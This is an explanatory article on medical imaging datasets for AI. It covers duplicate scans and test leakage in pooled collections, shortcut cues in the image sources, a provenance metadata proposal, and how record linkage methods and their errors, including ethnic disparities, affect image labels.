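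The same paper's reference list has odder cases. OpenNeuro, an open archive of brain imaging data, has issued a DOI for a dataset called "Descriptive name for this dataset", by "First Author and Second Author". Another dataset with a DOI lists its authors as Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, neurologists who died long before MRI existed. These look like tests or unedited templates and do no harm, but they have the same kind of identifier as a carefully documented clinical dataset.

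Even when a dataset has a DOI, its documentation often doesn't show where the images came from. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that in 49% of competition tasks, organisers did not report how they had selected cases, and in 43% they did not report which scanners they had used. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard, gave four well-known public imaging datasets an average score of 8% for provenance.

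### Dataset collections

Missing provenance matters more when developers pool datasets that others have released into one large training set, called a dataset collection. They do this mainly to get more images. Researchers running a multi-centre study, by contrast, decide in advance which patients to include and then gather them from several hospitals.

These collections have grown quickly, from about 1,000 CT scans in AbdomenCT-1K in 2020 to about 300,000 brain MRI scans in FOMO300k in 2025. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the provenance of nearly every collection they list as limited. Two of the collections include the original filenames, so users can at least look up individual scans.

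To find out how much these datasets overlap, the team built an even larger collection of 1,034 public datasets containing 564,885 three-dimensional images. They downloaded the datasets from sites such as The Cancer Imaging Archive, OpenNeuro, Hugging Face and Kaggle, then searched for scans that appeared more than once.

### How perceptual hashing finds copies

The simplest way to find copies is to compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's exact contents. This finds only unaltered copies, because converting a scan to another format or editing one word in its header changes the checksum completely.

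Perceptual hashing calculates a code from what the image looks like, so similar images get similar codes. Kirchhoff and colleagues used a simple version:

1. Resample the scan to a coarse grid of 16 by 16 by 16 points, which makes 4,096 points and removes fine detail.
2. Find the median brightness of those points.
3. Write 1 for every point brighter than the median and 0 for every other point. The resulting 4,096 bits are the scan's hash.
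4. Count the positions at which the hashes of two scans differ. This count is called the Hamming distance, and the team treated two scans as copies if it was 100 or less, about 2.4% of the bits.

A toy scan with four points shows why this works. If their brightness is 10, 40, 90 and 200, the median is 65 and the hash is 0011. Doubling the brightness of every point also doubles the median, so the hash is still 0011. But if cropping moves the values along one place, to 40, 90, 200 and 10, the hash becomes 0110 and half the bits change.

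Checking every scan against every other would take about 160 billion comparisons, so the team used a faster search that looks only for each scan's likely nearest matches. They tested it against a full search for 50,000 scans. Of the 5,552 that had a copy in another dataset within the distance limit, the fast search found the closest copy for 5,539.

### What the search found

| | Number |
|---|---|
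| Images in the collection | 564,885 |
| Images with at least one copy | 64,888 |
| Pairs of copies | 118,487 |
| Surplus copies removed | 40,635 |
| Images left | 524,250 |

Removing the surplus copies shrank the collection by 7.2%. There are many more pairs than surplus copies because every two copies of a scan count as a pair. A scan that appears in five datasets makes ten pairs but has only four surplus copies. Based on the figures in the table, about 24,000 different scans had copies, and each appeared 2.7 times on average.

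Hashing alone found 56,051 of the pairs, and in 44,727 of these the two hashes were identical. The team found the other 62,436 by adapting the method to particular datasets, for example by limiting the brightness range before hashing, and by tracing overlaps by hand. A developer who ran only the standard search would therefore have missed more than half the pairs.

The team counted the 782 OpenNeuro datasets as one when comparing the 1,034 datasets, which left 253. Of these, 136 shared at least some images with another dataset. The largest cluster connected 107 datasets, including the most widely used abdominal CT sets. The 7.2% is an average over the whole collection, so a developer who pools datasets only from that cluster could lose a much larger share.

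### Why the true number is higher

Kirchhoff and colleagues also checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each a scan and the closest match the search had found for it. Of 1,000 pairs the method had flagged as copies, 989 were copies, and so were 974 of 4,000 pairs it had not flagged. The method is therefore rarely wrong when it flags a pair, but it misses many copies. The team deliberately chose a strict limit so that they could trust the copies they found.

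The team picked the pairs according to their distance, and most of the missed copies lay just beyond the limit, so the 974 do not mean that the method misses a quarter of all copies. Many of the missed copies were also not strictly copies. Some were the same scan processed with different settings, and others were taken at different times after an injection of contrast dye. The team counted them because they cause much the same problem as exact copies, since a model trained on one and tested on the other is tested on a patient from its training data.

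Small edits can also stop the method from recognising copies. The team altered 883 CT scans and compared each with its original. The method still recognised 96.2% of the scans after the team limited their brightness range, but only 8.7% after it cut a strip two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) deep from every side. People often crop scans when preparing them for AI, so the count of 118,487 is a minimum.

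A badly chosen hash can also flag images that are not copies. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tried a common 64-bit hash on a set of children's chest X-rays that has no copies across its training and test sets. The hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies, because most chest X-rays look alike at that level of detail. They switched to comparing small versions of the images pixel by pixel, which flagged none.

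### From one liver scan to a leaking test

The LiTS scans show how copies spread. The makers of AbdomenCT-1K pooled LiTS with public scans collected for work on the kidney, pancreas and spleen. Separately, the makers of CT-ORG also used LiTS. The makers of AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a collection of about 10,000 CT scans, then drew on both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG. A LiTS scan can therefore reach AbdomenAtlas by two routes:

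- LiTS → AbdomenCT-1K → AbdomenAtlas 1.1
- LiTS → CT-ORG → AbdomenAtlas 1.1

The makers of a combined collection can prevent duplicate entries only by tracing the sources by hand, and its users have to repeat that work. For example, if a developer trains a model on AbdomenAtlas and tests it on CT-ORG, the model has already trained on some of the test scans, which is data leakage. The test still looks external because the two datasets have different names, makers and papers.

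Copies of training scans in a test set can inflate a model's score. For example, if a model outlines the liver correctly in 80% of new scans and 98% of its training scans, and 30 of 100 test scans are copies of training scans, its expected score is 85.4%. The developer would report that figure for new patients, although the true one is 80%.

Datasets can also overlap indirectly. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include AutoPET, a set of whole-body scans, although neither is a source of the other. Training on one and testing on the other therefore also leaks test data into training. To detect this, a developer has to trace both the training and test sets back to their original sources.

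### Audits of brain tumour scans on Kaggle

The effect of leakage on real scores is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Two audits from autumn 2026 examined the most popular brain tumour images on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share a dataset. The main dataset, known by its uploader's name, Nickparvar, pools three older sets: figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. It has about 7,000 MRI images, divided into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Papers routinely report accuracies above 95% on such data.

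Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. Nickparvar also contained 82.9% of SARTAJ, so a team that trains on Nickparvar and uses SARTAJ as an external test set is mostly testing on its own training images.

Some patients also appeared in both the training and test sets. Kaggle's copies have no patient numbers, but the original figshare release includes them, and its 3,064 images came from only 233 people. The auditors matched 201 test images to that release and found that 192 had another image of the same patient in the training set. Searching for duplicates cannot detect this overlap, because neighbouring slices through one tumour are different images.

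They then trained nine kinds of network and scored each with and without the duplicated test images. They expected removing the duplicates to lower the scores, but the average rose by 0.009 and the best networks' scores barely changed. The duplicates may have been harder than the other images, or the networks may not have trained long enough to memorise individual scans.

In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) used a slightly larger collection from the same three sources and found near-duplicates for about 36% of the test images. Six models scored 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set. On the 773 test images with no duplicates and no shared patients in the training data, they scored 90.3% to 91.7%.

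Vangala and colleagues removed only duplicates, whereas Asare also removed images of patients who were in the training data. Shared patients may therefore inflate scores more than shared files do, although the remaining 773 images may simply be harder. The original test clearly could not distinguish between the models. On 1,675 images from a separate dataset, after Asare had removed duplicates of the training data, the models' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%.

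Copies can also lose corrections. According to Nickparvar's documentation, SARTAJ's images of glioma, one of the three tumour types, were in the wrong categories, so the glioma test images came from figshare instead. Someone who downloads SARTAJ on its own gets the faulty labels without the warning.

### When the source gives away the diagnosis

Pooling causes a different problem when each diagnosis comes from a different source. A well-known example dates from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Few hospitals had released X-rays of patients with the disease, so many developers gathered them from published articles and online case collections. For comparison, they added older public X-rays of healthy people and of patients with other pneumonias. One popular source of these comparison images contained only children, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults.

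If a dataset combines 500 X-rays of adults with COVID-19 from one source and 500 X-rays of children without it from another, a model that has learned only to tell adults from children will score 100% on a test set from the same pool. In a hospital, it would diagnose every adult with COVID-19. The scanners, image sizes and file compression would also differ between the sources, so a model could use those as shortcuts as well as age. Removing duplicates would not help, since every image in the pool could be unique.

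The brain tumour audit measured this effect in Nickparvar, where the images without tumours come from Br35H and the images with tumours come largely from elsewhere. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program to detect tumours using only file details such as size, dimensions and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on images with tumours and its accuracy on images without) was 0.959, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best neural network, which used the scans themselves, reached 0.989.

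This does not prove that the networks ignored the tumours, since they saw only the pixels and not the file details. But pixels can carry traces of the same processing, so a high score on this test set doesn't show whether a network recognises tumours or image sources. The auditors recommend that developers routinely run this kind of file-only test, which takes minutes.

The test's result can vary with the data split. On the children's chest X-rays, the file details separated pneumonia from healthy lungs almost perfectly within the training set (0.992) but no better than chance on the official test set (0.496). Developers need to run the test on the split they use.

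### How pooling can over-weight some patients

Duplicate scans also change the mix of patients a model learns from. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 scans, and women make up 30% of the patients at A and 60% at B. Three public datasets include A's scans, and only one includes B's.

| | Each scan once | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Scans in the collection | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share from hospital A | 50% | 75% |
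| Share from women | 45% | 37.5% |

The copies of hospital A's images double the size of the collection without adding any patients. They also make the model fit hospital A's scanners, labelling habits and mostly male patients more closely. A developer who checks the sex ratio will find 37.5% women and may look for more, although removing the copies would restore the original balance.

Kirchhoff and colleagues warn of this effect and several others. Datasets that define a disease differently produce inconsistent labels, and datasets with different inclusion rules mix different kinds of patients. Some developers label the scans in one collection with a model trained on another, which could pass the imbalance on. Duplicates may also distort research on how performance improves with more data, because there are fewer distinct scans than stated.

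The Heidelberg team measured how many scans recur, which datasets share them and how often their method is right. They did not test whether the copies make any model less accurate or less fair, and they did not count copies by hospital, age, sex or ethnicity. These harms are plausible, but evidence on them has to come from other studies, and the two Kaggle audits give conflicting evidence on leakage.

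### The MAP metadata profile

Searching for copies afterwards misses many of them, so Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that the makers of a collection should record its sources as they build it. They propose a short form for this called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance), which the maker fills in on a website and publishes with the collection as a machine-readable text file (JSON). Its seven sections cover basic information, source datasets, duplicate handling, overlap between datasets, processing steps, contributors and notes.

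For an invented collection that pools LiTS and CT-ORG, the most important entries might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source dataset 1 | LiTS, reused in full |
| Source dataset 2 | CT-ORG, reused in part |
| Relationship to sources | Aggregation of both |
| Overlap between LiTS and CT-ORG | Confirmed, at image level |
| Duplicates removed | Yes |
| Method | Perceptual hashing, then tracing by hand |
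| Processing | Cropped to the abdomen |

The next developer can see from this that LiTS is not a fair test for a model trained on the collection. The entry on cropping is also useful because a hash search may fail to recognise cropped scans. If every dataset had such a profile, software could compare the lists of sources and flag any shared source before anyone pooled the images.

The website also holds about 526,000 hashes from the study. Developers can hash their scans on their own computers and upload only the hashes, so the check does not require sharing patients' images.

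MAP does not detect copies itself, and how useful it is depends on whether dataset makers know their sources and report them honestly. Makers can answer "unknown" in many fields. MAP also works at the level of whole datasets. An identifier for each image would be more precise, and DICOM files have one, but dataset makers often delete or change it when they remove patients' details, or lose it when they convert the files. The team recommends keeping the original identifiers wherever possible.

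MAP records source datasets much better than it records where the data originally came from, which is its main gap for questions about bias. It has no field for the hospital that took the scans, the years they were taken, how patients were selected, or the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. To find out whether a collection over-represents one hospital, a developer has to trace each of its sources back to the original dataset and hope that its makers recorded the hospital.

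## How data linkage works and what it adds to imaging data

Data linkage joins records that belong to the same person. It can link an image to facts that are often held in a different computer system, such as the patient's ethnicity, other illnesses, date of death and whether they turned out to have cancer. A developer may not have these facts even when they know which hospital took the image.

### What linkage adds to images

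Linkage can supply a label that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. *A Multi-million Mammography Image Dataset and Population-Based Screening Cohort* (Dembrower, Lindholm and Strand, 2019) describes the Cohort of Screen-Aged Women (CSAW), which covers 499,807 women whom the Stockholm region invited to breast screening between 2008 and 2015. Swedish personal identity numbers link the women's mammograms to the breast cancer register, which adds the date of each diagnosis, the size and type of the tumour, and whether it had spread to the lymph nodes. Biopsies had confirmed more than 99% of the diagnoses. A developer can therefore train a model on confirmed cancers and check whether it misses small tumours more often than large ones.

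The same link allowed the team to follow women whose screening had found nothing. They counted 1,938 interval cancers, which made up 29% of all interval and screen-detected cancers. A radiologist reviewed the earlier mammograms of some of the women with cancer. The radiologist could mark signs of a tumour in 72 women, and only the place where one later appeared in another 177.

A register also makes it easier to label healthy patients. In CSAW, a woman counts as healthy if the register has no cancer for her by the end of 2015. Hospitals without a register have to wait for her to come back. The Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) holds mammograms of about 116,000 women from four hospitals in Atlanta, and Jeong, Vey and colleagues (2022), in *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, report at least three years of follow-up for only a third of them. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and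 rule-in diagnostics* (2026) used the public part of EMBED, counted a woman as free of cancer only if she had a negative screen within 500 days, and excluded women whose status it could not establish. Of the 8,126 women left, 8.4% had cancer, compared with 3.2% in the full dataset. Part of the difference probably comes from the rule, because a biopsy is enough to label a woman with cancer, while a healthy woman has to return for another screen. The way women were selected for the public part may also contribute.

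Linkage also supplies patients' attributes, which the hospital still has in its own records even if de-identification deletes them from the image files. For EMBED, Emory attached age, race, ethnicity and insurance status to the mammograms, so researchers can compare a model's performance between the 42% of women recorded as African American and the 39% recorded as White. Race is unknown for 11% of the women and ethnicity for 18%.

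Linkage can also provide clinical context, because a model, like a radiologist, may need the patient's history to interpret an image. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) released laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and dates of death from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. According to *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, researchers can join the two datasets using their identifiers for patients, admissions and imaging studies.

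UK Biobank, a British research study, combines several of these uses. It has scanned about 100,000 of its 500,000 volunteers and aims to scan 60,000 of them again at least two years later. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* identified volunteers' later strokes, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from linked hospital, family doctor and death records. Hospital records are available for all volunteers, but *Role of primary and secondary care data in atrial fibrillation ascertainment* reports that only 230,060 had linked family doctor records as of June 2024. If only a family doctor has recorded a condition, a volunteer without those linked records could look healthy in the data.

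Finally, linkage identifies repeat patients. MIMIC-CXR has 227,835 examinations, about 3.5 per patient, and Johnson and colleagues assigned each patient a random number that identifies which examinations belong to the same person. Hospitals can mistakenly give one patient several record numbers. The MIMIC-IV team found a few such patients and merged their records. Otherwise, a developer could have put the same person in both the training and test sets.

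### The right patient but the wrong scan

An image linked to the right patient can still be given the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a patient has an X-ray in March while ill with pneumonia and another in June after a fall. A developer who joins X-rays to diagnoses by patient number alone may label the June image "pneumonia". *Beyond images* found that patient number alone was not enough to join MIMIC-CXR to MIMIC-IV, because one patient can have several hospital stays.

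In EMBED, radiologists marked 40,826 suspicious regions on the mammograms, and staff recorded a pathology result for each finding. When a single examination had two or more findings in the same breast, the software could not match each result to its region. This left 8,378 regions, about a fifth, that someone would have to link by hand.

Altered dates make linkage harder. In *Demonstration of Interoperability Between MIDRC and N3C*, Whitney, Baccile and colleagues (2025) linked two large US resources from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) holds images with shifted dates, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) holds health records with real ones. The team knew which patients were in both but could not look up an X-ray by its date. Shifting the dates had not changed the number of days between a patient's events, so the team compared the time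 between each patient's positive COVID-19 test and chest X-ray in the two resources and accepted only exact matches.

This step reduced the sample from 236 patients to 117, because some had no recorded test or X-ray in N3C, some had a different interval, and some had several possible matches. The team then predicted severe illness with an AUROC of 0.67 from the images, 0.69 from the clinical records and 0.73 from both. Only 22 of the 139 images came from severe cases, and the margins of error overlap widely, so the study shows that the link is possible but not that it improves prediction.

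### Matching on one number or on rules

Linkage error consists of missed matches, where linkage fails to join two records of the same person, and false matches, where it joins two records of different people.

The simplest method is to join records that share a unique number, as CSAW did. It works well when both sources record the number accurately. Some numbers, such as Britain's National Health Service (NHS) numbers, include an arithmetic check that catches many typing mistakes. But a valid number can still belong to the wrong person. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) gives the example of a system that assigns the same NHS number to a pair of twins.

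Without a reliable shared number, linkers can match records using rules, such as requiring surname, date of birth and sex to agree. This is called deterministic linkage, a term that also covers matching on a single number. Johnson and colleagues used rules to link MIMIC-IV patients to Massachusetts death records. They first listed every pair that agreed exactly on first and last name, on social security number, or on last name and date of birth. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the remaining details agreed, and applied their rules in order until only unlikely pairs were left.

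The process linked 65,805 people. About 78% of the links matched exactly on last name, date of birth and social security number, and another 18% matched on last name and date of birth but had a slightly different first name. Patients who died in another state would not be in the Massachusetts records, so the dataset would show them as alive unless the hospital itself recorded the death.

Strict rules make few false matches, because two different people rarely agree on every detail. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains that they also miss many true matches, because a single typing error or blank field can prevent a match. Rules work poorly when the sources share few details. In *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage*, Lendle, Kollhorst and Intemann (2025) tried to join German health insurance claims to cancer registers using birth year,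 sex, area of residence and details of the diagnosis, and checked the results against a more reliable link. Exact matching found only 28% of the true pairs, and 41% of its links were false. The best method, a machine learning model trained on the known pairs, found 81%, and 23% of its links were false. A third of the 42,817 patients in the registers had the same birth year, sex, area and quarter of diagnosis as someone else, so no method could reliably tell them apart using those details alone.

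### Matching by score

Score-based matching, or probabilistic linkage, adds up the evidence from several fields, so one mistake need not break a match. Most versions follow a theory that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, explain it step by step. For each field, such as surname, the linker estimates two probabilities:

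- The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of typing errors and changes of name.
- The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, in other words by coincidence.

A pair of records gets a weight of log2(m/u) for each field that agrees and log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative, for each field that disagrees. The weights add up to a score, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

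In this invented example, a hospital compares a chest X-ray patient with an entry in a cancer register.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.6 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 13.2 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −5.6 |

If all three fields agree, the score is 6.6 + 13.2 + 1.0 = 20.8. Agreement on sex adds little, because half of all strangers agree on it too. If a clerk at the register mistyped the surname, the pair gets −4.3 instead of 6.6 for that field, and its score falls to 9.9. A linker that accepts only pairs scoring at least 12 then misses this one. In a dataset that treats everyone without a linked register entry as healthy, the X-ray of a patient with cancer then gets the label "no cancer".

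Linkers can penalize small errors less by giving credit for partial agreement. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one letter out of six, so they agree by 5/6, or 0.83, and the pair would score well above 12. Partial credit does not help when a patient has taken a new surname.

To estimate m, researchers often start from pairs of records that already agree on a reliable identification number. If year of birth differs in 5% of those pairs, its m is 0.95. The u-probability depends on how common a value is, so *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* varies the weights with the rarity of the name. In the example above, with the same m, agreement on a surname that one person in 100,000 has would add 16.5 points instead of 6.6.

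Adding the weights is valid only if each field agrees or disagrees independently of the others, which is often untrue. Twins share a surname and a date of birth, so twins of the same sex would score 20.8 in this example despite being different people. A linker would need their first names to tell them apart.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how many missed and false matches there are, and reducing one kind usually increases the other. Suppose the hospital has X-rays of 10,000 people, the register has 5,000 entries, and 100 people are in both. There are 50 million possible pairs, almost all of them of different people. With the probabilities in the table above, the linker should expect these numbers of pairs:

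| Fields that agree | Score | Pairs from the same person | Pairs from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.8 | 91 | 25 |
| Surname and date of birth | 14.2 | 1 | 25 |
| Date of birth and sex | 9.9 | 5 | 2,475 |

A threshold of 12 joins 92 of the 100 people correctly but makes 50 false matches. Raising it to 15 halves the false matches and loses about one true match. Lowering it to 9 finds the five people with misrecorded surnames but adds 2,475 false matches. The remedy is to compare more information, such as first names, with an m of 0.90 and a u of 0.01. The pair with the misspelt surname then scores 16.4 if the first names agree, while most of the coincidental pairs drop further below the threshold.

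Fellegi and Sunter proposed two score thresholds, with staff reviewing the uncertain record pairs that fall between them. They proved that this method leaves the fewest uncertain pairs for any chosen error rates, according to *(Almost) all of entity resolution*.

Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, measured the same trade-off in English hospital records of mothers and babies. They knew the right mother for 72,817 babies from a separate source that included NHS numbers. They linked the records again without those numbers, using details such as hospital, mother's age and length of pregnancy.

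| | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 45 | Exact rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies linked to a mother | 99.6% | 89.3% | 48.5% |
| Links that were false | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Harron and colleagues suggest using two linkage thresholds, a high one to identify people with a disease and a low one to identify people without it, and leaving out anyone in between. For an imaging dataset, this would mean labelling an X-ray "cancer" only when the link to the register is strong, and "no cancer" only when no register entry is even a weak match. The labels would be more accurate, but the dataset would leave out the patients whose records are hardest to match.

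### Blocking

Comparing every record in one file with every record in another soon becomes impractical. Two files of 10,000 people make 100 million pairs, and two files of a million make a trillion. Linkers therefore use blocking, comparing only records that share some detail. Sayers and colleagues give the example of two files of 10,000 people split evenly across ten regions. Comparing only within regions leaves 1,000 × 1,000 pairs in each, or 10 million in total.

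Blocking treats every pair outside a block as a non-match. If records are blocked by region, a woman's mammogram in one region is never scored against her cancer diagnosis in another, however well her name and date of birth agree. In the German study, Lendle and colleagues compared only records whose diagnosis dates were within 90 days of each other, and lost 13 true pairs whose dates were further apart. Linkers can lose fewer pairs by blocking several times on different details, as the first step for MIMIC-IV did, so that an error in one detail does not rule a pair out.

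### Linking without sharing names

Privacy law often prevents two organisations from showing each other patients' names. In privacy-preserving linkage, they convert the names into codes and compare those instead. The simplest method is a hash function with a secret key that both organisations use. It always turns the same name and date of birth into the same meaningless string, so a patient gets the same code in both places. But one wrong letter changes the whole code, and the patient's records won't match.

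A Bloom filter allows surnames to be matched despite small spelling errors. Software splits each surname into pairs of letters, and each pair sets a few positions to one in a long row of zeros. "Steele" gives st, te, ee, el and le, and "Steel" gives the first four. The two rows are therefore mostly alike, and a linker can score their similarity without seeing either name. However, a common surname produces a pattern that appears often, which could help an attacker guess the name.

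Several companies now sell systems that turn patients' details into such codes, or tokens. *Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* (Meinecke, Diaz-Decaro and colleagues, 2026) warns that tokens from one system rarely work in another, and recommends using the same system across studies. Most of its authors work in the drug industry, and one works for a company that provides linkage.

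Many projects also follow the separation principle, by which linkers see identifiers and analysts see health data, but neither sees both. A typical project works like this:

1. The hospital gives each patient a temporary number. It sends the linker these numbers with names and dates of birth, but no images or diagnoses.
2. The cancer register does the same with its own temporary numbers.
3. The linker decides which records belong together and produces a list of paired numbers.
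4. The analysts receive the images and diagnoses under the temporary numbers and use the list to join them.

In the COVID-19 study, the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis acted as the linker, or "honest broker", for both resources. A Singapore dental registry splits the task differently. According to its *Data Resource Profile*, staff match patients on the national identity number and then replace it with an encrypted one, and a separate custodian holds the file that could be used to reverse the replacement. Imaging projects also have to remove any names printed into the pixels before analysts receive the images.

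Keeping linkage separate from analysis protects patients but makes linkage errors harder to find. Analysts don't see names, so they cannot notice that two linked records have different ones. The linkers don't see clinical data, so they cannot notice that a man's record has been joined to a caesarean birth. Analysts can still check the links if the linkers give them the match score for each pair of records and a summary of who was left unlinked.

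### Measuring linkage quality

The best way to measure linkage error is with a reference sample, a set of records whose true matches are known from a better source. The linker runs the usual method on the sample and counts the errors. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the method finds, and positive predictive value is the share of its links that are correct. In the English study, the method with a threshold of 20 linked 72,520 of the 72,817 babies, 71,884 of them to the right mother, so its sensitivity was 98.7% and its positive predictive value was 99.1%.

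Reference samples are rare, and they may be easier to link than the rest of the data. In the English sample, 0.4% of babies had no link, compared with about 2% nationally, which suggests that the sample hospitals kept better records than average.

Without a reference sample, analysts can look for impossible links, such as a scan dated after the patient's death. *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) proposes adding invented people to one of the files. Any link to an invented person must be false, so analysts can use the number of these links to estimate how many links to real people are false. If they add 1,000 invented people to a file of 10,000 and 20 of them get links, about 200 of the links to real people are probably false, which would be 10% if there were 2,000 such links.

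The method assumes that people with a match have the same mix of characteristics, such as birth year and postcode, as people without one. Robach and colleagues caution that this may not hold when linking a group of patients to a disease register, which is a common case in imaging. For example, people with cancer are older than average, so the invented people may be too easy to tell apart from real patients, and the estimate of false links may be too low.

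Many projects report only the match rate, the share of records that got a link. This rate counts false matches as successes, so the English match rate of 99.6% was higher than the share of babies linked to the right mother. It also does not show whether one group of patients is overrepresented among the unlinked records. Linkage to a register of deaths or cancers has no obvious target match rate, because not every patient should have a record there. MIMIC-IV's linkage joined 11% of the hospital's patients to a death record, but most of the others were presumably alive, so the 11% does not show how many deaths the linkage missed.

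A small linkage error rate can also make many of the positive labels wrong when the disease is rare. Suppose a developer links 100,000 scanned people to a cancer register, and 1,000 of them have cancer. If the linkage finds all 1,000 but wrongly joins one in every 200 healthy people to someone else's cancer record, it adds 495 false cancers. The linkage is correct for 99.5% of the people, but about a third of the images labelled "cancer" come from people who do not have it.

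## Who is missed by linkage, and what that does to a model

A linkage that is right for 99 patients in 100 can still be much less accurate for some groups than for others. *Ethnic bias in data linkage* (Grath-Lone, Libuy and colleagues, 2021) uses the term ethnic bias when false or missed matches are more likely for particular ethnic groups. Error rates can also vary with age, place of residence and state of health. In an imaging dataset, these errors can leave one group's images with worse labels than another's.

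### Which patients linkage misses

England's hospital statistics give each patient a code, and researchers assume that records with the same code belong to the same person. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that produce this code on 166,406 intensive-care admissions of children and teenagers. A national audit had separately established the patients' identities. The rules require sex and date of birth to agree, along with the NHS number or, failing that, the postcode. They missed 4.1% of the true matches and wrongly joined 0.2% of the records that had no true match. Because a missed match makes a returning patient look like a new one, the rules understated the readmission rate by 3.8%.

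Compared with White patients, Black patients had 3.6 times the odds of at least one missed match and 4.1 times the odds of a false match. For Asian patients, the odds were 1.35 and 3.2 times as high. The false-match figures are rough because they rest on only 82 patients. But both errors were more common in the same groups, so stricter or looser matching rules would only have traded one error for the other.

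Illness can also make patients harder to link. In the English study of mothers and babies described earlier, Harron and colleagues compared the 297 babies whom linkage missed with the 71,884 whom it linked correctly. Of the missed babies, 30% had a medical condition, compared with 9% of the linked babies, and 3% were stillborn, compared with 0.5%. Missed babies were also more often from non-White families.

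The pattern is less clear in adults' records. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, 2026) tested score-based matching on 62,000 hand-checked pairs of records from four sources in Indiana. Linkage found 85% to 99% of true matches, depending on the racial group and the source. (The results section gives 58% as the lowest figure, but only the abstract's 85% fits the other results.) Much of the variation was between sources. Matching was less accurate for Black, White and Asian babies in the newborn screening records than for the same racial groups in the state's main health record exchange. The study counted a pair under a racial group only if both records gave the same race, and about 60% of the exchange's records gave none, so the patients with the poorest records may be missing from the comparison.

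In *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018) used four Australian hospital and emergency datasets in which specialist linkage units had already identified the records that belonged to the same person. Linkage was worse for younger people in all four datasets. In three, it missed more matches for people in remote areas. In Western Australia's hospital data, it found 90% of matches for people in remote areas, compared with 96% for people in major cities. Income and education had no consistent effect. Linkage worked best for the best-off patients in Western Australia but worst for them in the New South Wales hospital data.

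A 2010 review, *Data Linkage*, covered 14 studies that compared ethnic groups. Seven found lower linkage rates in minorities, five found no difference, and one found lower rates for Australian-born mothers, who more often used private hospitals that did not supply full names. Local record-keeping probably explains many of these contradictions, so a developer cannot assume that linkage misses the same groups everywhere.

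### Frequent errors and unusual errors

Linkage can work worse for one group because clerks make more mistakes in its members' names, or because the mistakes are a kind that the matching software handles badly. For example, a clinic might record only half of a two-part name, or two clinics might spell a Chinese name differently in the Latin alphabet. More careful registration would reduce the number of mistakes. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) points out that name comparison tends to be geared towards English names, so unusual kinds of variation call for better matching software.

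Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. They used North Carolina's voter register, which gives each voter a permanent number, and compared yearly copies from 2011 to 2022 to see how the same person's name varied. They then took 848,566 records, put errors of these real kinds into about 10% of forenames and 10% of surnames, and tried to link the damaged records back to the originals. They ran the experiment under three conditions:

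1. Errors were equally common in every ethnic group and of the same kinds.
2. Errors were equally common, but each group had the kinds of error found in its own records.
3. Each group had its own kinds of error, and errors were much more common in minority groups.

They set the match threshold so that linkage would miss about 20% of voters overall, and compared names by spelling, giving more credit for agreement on a rare name. The share of missed matches was 5 percentage points higher for Hispanic voters than for White voters under both the first and second conditions, and 36 points higher under the third. For Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters, the gaps were 12, 11 and 60 points. Unequal numbers of errors therefore caused most of the gap in this experiment, and different kinds of error added almost nothing. Some gap remained even when the errors were identical, probably because names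 differ in length, structure and rarity.

The table gives the results for the third condition, for spelling comparison and for a new method that Lam and colleagues propose.

| Voters | Missed, by spelling | Missed, new method | Extra false matches compared with White voters, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 18% | – |
| Black | 24% | 19% | 4 points |
| Asian | 46% | 22% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 52% | 28% | 15 points |
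| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 75% | 34% | 35 points |

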